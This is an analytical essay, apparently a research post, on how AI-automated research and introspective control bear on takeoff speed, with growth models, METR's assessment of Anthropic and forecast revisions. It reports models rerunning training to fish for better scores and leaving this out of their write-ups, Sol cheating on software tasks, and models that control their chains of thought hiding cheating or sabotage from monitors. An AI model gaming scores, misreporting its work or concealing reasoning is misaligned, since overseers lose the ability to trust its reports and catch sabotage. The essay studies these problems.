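There is less evidence on how well models choose which problems to work on. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety, asking which proposal experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The test measures agreement with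 the researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

The Decoder reports that people at Anthropic now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Models could still have poor judgement about big questions if most of those decisions are small. According to the same report, Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach.

An outer loop can also select among research ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed ideas and software tested them. Within ten rounds, the search found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary GRPO, but the ideas tended to stop improving early. When the researchers instead trained the proposing model on the test results, its average idea improved but its best ideas didn't, because it settled on simple ones. So selection can replace some of a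 researcher's judgement, but the ideas can lack variety, as in other training loops.

### What could explain the failures?

Missing knowledge explains some of these failures. The library and journal helped Lim and colleagues' agent a good deal, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents seemed not to know how much evidence a good conference paper requires. But knowledge alone was not enough. The post-training agent repeatedly received suggestions for other strategies, and Owen and Bye report that even a model with access to the SDPO paper fell short of the original result.

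Weak feedback may explain much of the contrast between TasteVal and the two rejected papers. Every submission in TasteVal received a score, while the agents writing papers had only reviews, which mixed fatal objections with minor ones. Anthropic likewise concluded from its own AI researchers that automated research is already practical when the outcome can be graded, and that the bottleneck is designing the evaluations. A good AI reviewer might provide the missing feedback, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether theirs was good, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

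But the post-training agents also had scores, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why they kept their strategies. One difference from TasteVal is the model, since Lim and colleagues ran their controlled tests on Opus 4.6, which is considerably older than Opus 5.5. Another is what the agent had to read. TasteVal's Researcher got a report on each experiment and never saw the code, while the post-training agent handled its own code and logs. Lim and colleagues suspect that such details distract the agent from considering whether its plan is still worth the remaining time. Running Opus 5.5 in both set-ups would help to separate these explanations. Newer models still have some weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

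A third possible cause is training that rewards impressive reports. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress in Epoch AI's test, they reran almost identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point between identical runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were.

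METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, also found that Sol cheated on the group's software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Reinforcement learning could produce this behaviour by rewarding exploits that the verifier misses. However, no study has traced Epoch AI's results to training. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims that the data did not support. The models in Epoch AI's test had noticed the problem but failed to report it properly, so better self-monitoring would not have fixed that failure.

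The post-training agents did lack control over the course of their work, and this lowered their scores. But the failing results and the alternative strategy were both already written down, so the ability to change activations on request would not obviously have helped. An external remedy may be enough. Lim and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to choose between continuing and switching after every evaluation. They also suggest restarting runs from the same point, letting some continue and others switch, and training the agent on which did better. The model would then learn from an outer loop when to change its plan, much as earlier models learned to check and backtrack through reinforcement learning.

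### An experiment on introspective control

None of these studies measured introspective control, so they can't show whether more of it would have helped. An experiment could test this by changing a model's control over its activations while leaving its knowledge and feedback the same. The restarts that Lim and colleagues used provide a good starting point:

1. Save a large number of research runs partway through. Continue each several times with the old plan and several times with a new one, to find out which choice is better on average. Keep equal numbers of cases where switching is better and where staying is better.
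2. Make two copies of a model. Train one to keep a concept active, or to suppress it, while it copies unrelated text, and reward it according to its activations. Train the other on the same text with random rewards. Check that only the first copy gains control over concepts it hasn't practised, and that the two are still equally good at coding and mathematics.
3. Give both copies the saved runs, and let them decide whether to switch.

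A simple score for these decisions is

$$D = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{switching is better}) - P(\text{switch} \mid \text{staying is better})$$

A copy gets 0 if it always switches or never switches, and 1 if it always chooses correctly. Giving both extremes 0 matters because the agents in the existing studies made both kinds of mistake, dropping good plans and keeping bad ones. A model that simply switched more often would drop more bad plans, but also more good ones.

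The experiment should also test whether outside help can serve the same purpose. The second copy could make the decisions again under two more conditions. In one, a separate program would read its activations and give it a written report of any sign that the plan was failing. In the other, a fresh copy of the model would review the run, and the harness would carry out its recommendation automatically.

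| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The first copy gets a higher $D$, and outside help doesn't close the gap | Introspective control improves research decisions in a way that is hard to replace |
| The first copy gets a higher $D$, but outside help closes the gap | Introspective control is useful, but a harness can replace it |
| The copies get the same $D$ | The failures probably have another cause |

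Three restarts would be far too few. If the first copy made the right decision 75% of the time ($D = 0.5$) and the second 60% ($D = 0.2$), the researchers would need about 150 saved runs per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Making the decisions would take little compute, but finding out which choice was better would take several hours of training for each saved run. Small models and short projects would reduce the training needed, though the results might then apply less well to research that takes months.

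Finding no difference would not rule out that a broader kind of introspective control matters, because practice at holding "citrus" in mind might teach only a narrow skill unrelated to judging a research plan. The researchers could train further copies on other kinds of control, such as finding a rewarded internal state by trial and error, and see whether any of them improved $D$. It would take less work to measure control and $D$ in many existing models and look for a correlation. But more capable models might do better on both measures for unrelated reasons, so a correlation would not show that control caused the better decisions.

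## What follows for arguments about how fast AI could take off?

If such an experiment found that introspective control helps models make research decisions, it would mean that today's models waste some of their effort. That alone would not show that takeoff will be slow, because the speed also depends on what drives takeoff and whether the waste grows or shrinks as models improve.

### Redesign, continual learning and automated research

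In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve its own algorithms. He took human evolution as evidence that the gains could be large. Our ancestors' brains grew several times larger within a few million years, and natural selection would hardly have kept favouring larger brains if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. An AI that redesigns its own algorithms has to know something about how they work, so this argument relies more on an AI's insight into its own thinking than the others do.

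Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that a kind of AI that learns continually, as people do, will replace language models. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. Such an AI would keep changing as it worked, not just during separate training runs, but it would not need introspective control to do so. A child learns to talk without deliberately controlling her synapses.

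The argument from automated research requires less than either. It needs AI that can do the work of AI researchers, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Human researchers built today's models without being able to adjust their own neurons at will. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists six feedback loops that could speed up AI development. In two of them, an AI fine-tunes its own weights or changes its own harness. In the other four, it works on something other than itself, by helping to make better chips or train the next model.

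Evidence that models can barely set their own activations therefore has little bearing on the third argument, which is also the closest to what AI companies are doing. How well an AI controls the course of a long project does affect the argument, but only by degree. An AI researcher that sticks with bad plans is less productive than one that doesn't, and a growth model can include that loss.

### A model of growth with a loss in it

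Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power (compute) it takes to train a model of a given ability. Let $R$ be research effort. Economists often describe the growth of ideas with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones (1995), and Ord and others apply it to AI:

$$\frac{A'}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5. The exponent $\beta$ reflects how ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by about 24% unless research effort rises to compensate.

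When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, better software lets the same chips do more research. With a fixed supply of chips and suitable units, $R = mA$, where $m$ is the share of research productivity that remains after losses from poor control. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{A'}{A} = c\,m^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, growth speeds up as $A$ rises. If it is smaller, growth slows down.

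A constant loss doesn't affect this condition. With $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, growth falls to $0.5^{0.6}$, or about 66%, of what it would have been, but it still accelerates. A loss that gets worse as software improves is another matter. If $m$ falls in proportion to $A^{-\delta}$, research effort grows only as $A^{1-\delta}$, and acceleration requires

$$\lambda(1-\delta) > \beta$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, acceleration disappears once $\delta$ reaches 1/3.

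The table shows these cases if $A$ initially grew at a rate that would double it every six months, not counting any constant loss. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured $m$ or $\delta$.

| Loss from poor control | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months | 1.6 months | 2.7 years |
| Constant, $m = 0.5$ | 8.5 months | 2.4 months | 4.1 years |
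| Growing, $\delta = 1/3$ | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 5.0 years |
| Growing, $\delta = 1/2$ | 6.2 months | 11.6 months | 7.2 years |

Ten doublings make $A$ about a thousand times larger. A system that always wastes half its research reaches that point about a year and a half late, with progress still accelerating. At $\delta = 1/3$, progress never accelerates, and by the time $A$ has grown that much, the system is only a tenth as productive as it could be.

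AI researcher Nathan Lambert titled a March 2026 essay "Lossy self-improvement". The phrase fits all three lower rows, but only the last two rule out acceleration. A sceptic about fast takeoff therefore needs to argue that the losses grow.

Bad plans might waste more effort as AI systems become more capable, because those systems will take on longer projects, where a bad plan could go unnoticed for a month instead of an afternoon. Most of the available evidence points the other way, but it comes from short tasks. The rapid gains in TasteVal suggest that $m$ is rising on problems with quick and clear feedback. There is no comparable series of measurements for projects that last months.

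### Is the return on research high enough?

The condition that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ is the same as saying that $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research, is greater than 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate it without knowing either exponent. If software and research effort both grow steadily, then

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

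where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are their continuous growth rates.

The data for this calculation are poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency improves threefold, 3.5-fold or tenfold a year, the last two of which cover all stages of training. Suppose, in line with estimates they cite, that a third of research spending goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on compute, which grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about threefold a year, and the return to research is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.1, depending on the estimate of $g_A$. The first is at the threshold and the last is well above it.

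A high return to research isn't sufficient either, because better software has to lead back to more research. The full condition in the paper is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $C$ is the capability of AI models. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in software efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. If the product of the three $\varepsilon$ terms is greater than 1, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, which continues even if the supply of people and chips stays fixed. None of the terms refers to introspection. Poor judgement would lower $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, because a model that chooses bad experiments adds less to research than we would expect from its test scores.

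They calibrated this roughly using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger and might become self-sustaining in the near future.

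An earlier estimate from Forethought, a research organisation, sounds more dramatic. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that automated software research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates can be right, because Davidson and Houlden were asking what would happen after AI had taken over the research completely, while Cunningham and colleagues were asking about AI that still assists people.

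Some of the disagreement is only about words. In a note for METR (July 2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, point out that Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A person can therefore deny that recursive self-improvement has begun and still expect AI progress to double in speed.

An acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Training loops work best where a verifier can easily check the result, as it can in much of the work of improving algorithms. AI could therefore become extremely good at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or judging a policy. Salvaggio similarly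 objects that better scores on automatically checkable tasks do not imply progress in the other abilities that sustained self-improvement would need.

Even within AI research, speeding up the parts that AI can easily improve may soon add little to overall progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step a hundred times more efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency does not even double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can also help with the other step.

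### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

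If experiments and researchers are equally important, and neither can easily replace the other, a simple model of research effort is

$$R = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiments}}$$

If the number of experiments is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to $A$, research effort grows only as $A^{1/2}$. Acceleration then requires $\lambda/2$ to exceed $\beta$, and the illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.4 don't meet that condition. This is mathematically the same as the last row of the table, where poor control did steadily more harm. We therefore couldn't tell from a slowdown in AI progress alone whether bad judgement or a lack of chips had caused it.

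But better software also lets researchers run each experiment with less compute, since by definition a model of a given ability then takes less to train. A laboratory could run more experiments at the same scale, and the bottleneck would be milder than the formula implies. This helps less if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones, so some improvements may help only large models.

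The central question is how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to answer it in 2025 by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A shortage of data, chips to run AI researchers, or people to do tasks that AI still does badly could also hold research back. In their July note, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

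The supply of chips can also grow, because companies earn more money from more capable models and can spend it on more chips and data. This economic loop could keep the acceleration going, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, because people have to build factories and power stations.

Good judgement matters more when chips are scarce. A researcher who recognises after ten hours that a forty-hour run is useless can use the remaining thirty hours of compute for something else. If AI labour is plentiful but experiments are limited, poor control will do most of its harm by wasting experiments. Control and compute are therefore not entirely separate limits, because a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments.

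### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, most estimates of the feedback loop relied on surveys and public benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

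The team's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies gave 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

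METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, and that other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing.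 But some of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, she assumed a factor of two to three.
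2. Better algorithms require labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the experiments stay the same, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace after several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close, but such reports have been unreliable. In the spring of 2026, the company's researchers reported a fourfold gain from the Mythos model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) cited an outside estimate that the true gain was about 1.6 times, which would have sped up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the gain from output instead of staff impressions. Anthropic had reported that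 its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and the new code is as good as the old, a standard model gives a gain of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times. This estimate counted only the help with coding.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers an explanation that needs a smaller gain in labour. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips for experiments as well. METR's confidence about compute concerned training runs, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with compute for research and development. He uses a model in which

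$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

In this model, ten times the labour with the same compute, or four times the labour with three times the compute, speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.5. Tadepalli calculates that if growth in research compute is treated as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

METR's finding of faster progress is evidence that the loop has become considerably stronger than the surveys behind the 9% figure implied. But even if the finding is exactly right, it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without extra chips. A company can triple its research compute in a good year, but it may not be able to do so every year.

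Anthropic's progress sped up even though its models had only weak control over their activations and, in some tests, poor judgement about when to change plans. If METR is roughly right, the acceleration was large. But people still set the company's direction, and the assessment does not show how far the models could have gone on their own.

Regulators and companies may also need to act before research is fully automated. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February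 report criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating it completely.

### How forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI could replace the staff of a leading laboratory. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little. Less than three months later, they revised the forecasts sharply in response to the METR assessment.

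Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that using AI has by itself sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

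They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date is a median, and it moves later if the model also has to match a slower pace in May 2026.

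The rough agreement among the four methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely on recent data from the same company. The full model in particular depends on METR's estimate, including the guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, AI alone would have made progress less than about 1.45 times as fast, since half of the extra 0.9 is 0.45. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

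The first method is the most relevant to control. "Research taste" is the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. In a typical run of the full model, AI matches a median researcher at this by September 2026. TasteVal is more consistent with this forecast than the tests of whole research projects, in which agents often judged their plans badly. So the forecast assumes that judgement will keep improving at its recent pace, including on problems without a score. A sceptic who thinks that models lack control over long projects should dispute this assumption.

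Other forecasters have also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many people who remain sceptical. None of these forecasts depends on a model gaining access to its own activations.

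### Gains that arrive in cycles

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, so each small gain immediately helps produce the next. A system that depends on outer loops improves in steps instead. Someone or something has to propose a change, run the experiments, train or edit the model, test the result and deploy it, and the old version keeps doing the research until that is done.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and he shows that it determines what kind of growth is possible. In the continuous model with $\lambda$ greater than $\beta$, $A$ becomes infinite at some definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but people often use the curve to describe an extremely abrupt takeoff. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th cycle. Ord proves that when gains come in cycles, $A$ can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows without limit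 and

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty$$

The cycles therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly. If they can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and even enormous gains per cycle can't produce an infinite result.

In a thought experiment from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. After four years, the speed would be infinite. But suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because factories and tests need that long. The first five cycles then last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so computers are 32 times faster after four years. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year.

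A minimum cycle time thus rules out a vertical asymptote but still allows very fast growth. If each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than the last, growth would be faster than exponential even with cycles of fixed length. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote to be the default once the model includes cycles.

Dependence on outer loops makes a takeoff more stepwise and more expensive, but not necessarily slow. How long each step takes depends on what is being changed. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved their agents' code in about one to two weeks, while training a new large model can take months. A company with faster AI researchers could shorten the planning and coding, but training and testing would still take time.

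Testing may be the hardest part to shorten. Developers can find out within an hour whether a change helps with ten-minute tasks. To find out whether it helps with month-long projects, they have to run long projects or trust a shorter test that might mislead them. Running many tests in parallel makes the results more reliable but doesn't produce them sooner, and it uses more chips. As models improve, the abilities that matter most will increasingly be the ones that take longest to test.

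Cycles also give people opportunities to intervene, because a laboratory can examine each new model before using it to develop the next one. But Ord warns that rapid self-improvement could make the jump between releases so large that society has no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

### What more online control could change

An outer loop can strengthen models' control over their thinking, as it strengthened checking and backtracking. In April 2026, METR researchers trained four reasoning models on a small set of examples in which the reasoning followed instructions about how to reason. According to METR's *Notes*, the models' average score for controlling their chain of thought on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The score is still low, but a modest amount of ordinary training tripled it.

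If better control only cuts waste, its effect on takeoff is limited, because a system cannot recover more productivity than it was losing. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so that growth would normally slow down, and that poor control wastes half of all research. If control improves so fast that $m$ rises in proportion to $A^{1/2}$, growth speeds up instead, because $0.4 \times 1.5$ is 0.6, which exceeds $\beta$. But $m$ rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 by the time $A$ has grown fourfold, and growth then slows again. If $\lambda$ already exceeds $\beta$, growth would accelerate anyway, and the same improvement would make that happen sooner.

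Better control could also make models harder to oversee. Developers read chains of thought for signs of cheating or sabotage, and a model that can control its written reasoning could leave those signs out. This would matter more in a fast takeoff, when people would have less time to examine each new model in other ways.

Models that learn while they work would bring a larger change. An agent that discovers a better way to debug a training run can write it down in its notes, but its weights stay the same until the next round of training. If it could turn the lesson into a lasting skill the same day, the generation time for that kind of improvement would fall from months to hours. Progress would then look more like the continuous curve and the takeoff that Byrnes expects. Online steering would help by producing better attempts to learn from, but the model could still learn automatically, without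 understanding or directing the changes to its weights.

Shorter cycles would leave less time to check each change, and unchecked changes can do harm, as they did to the robot agent that kept every rewrite. A model that updated itself every hour would need a verifier to catch bad lessons within the hour. Proof checkers and test suites can do this for some mathematics and code, but nobody has an equally fast way to tell whether a month-long research plan is good.
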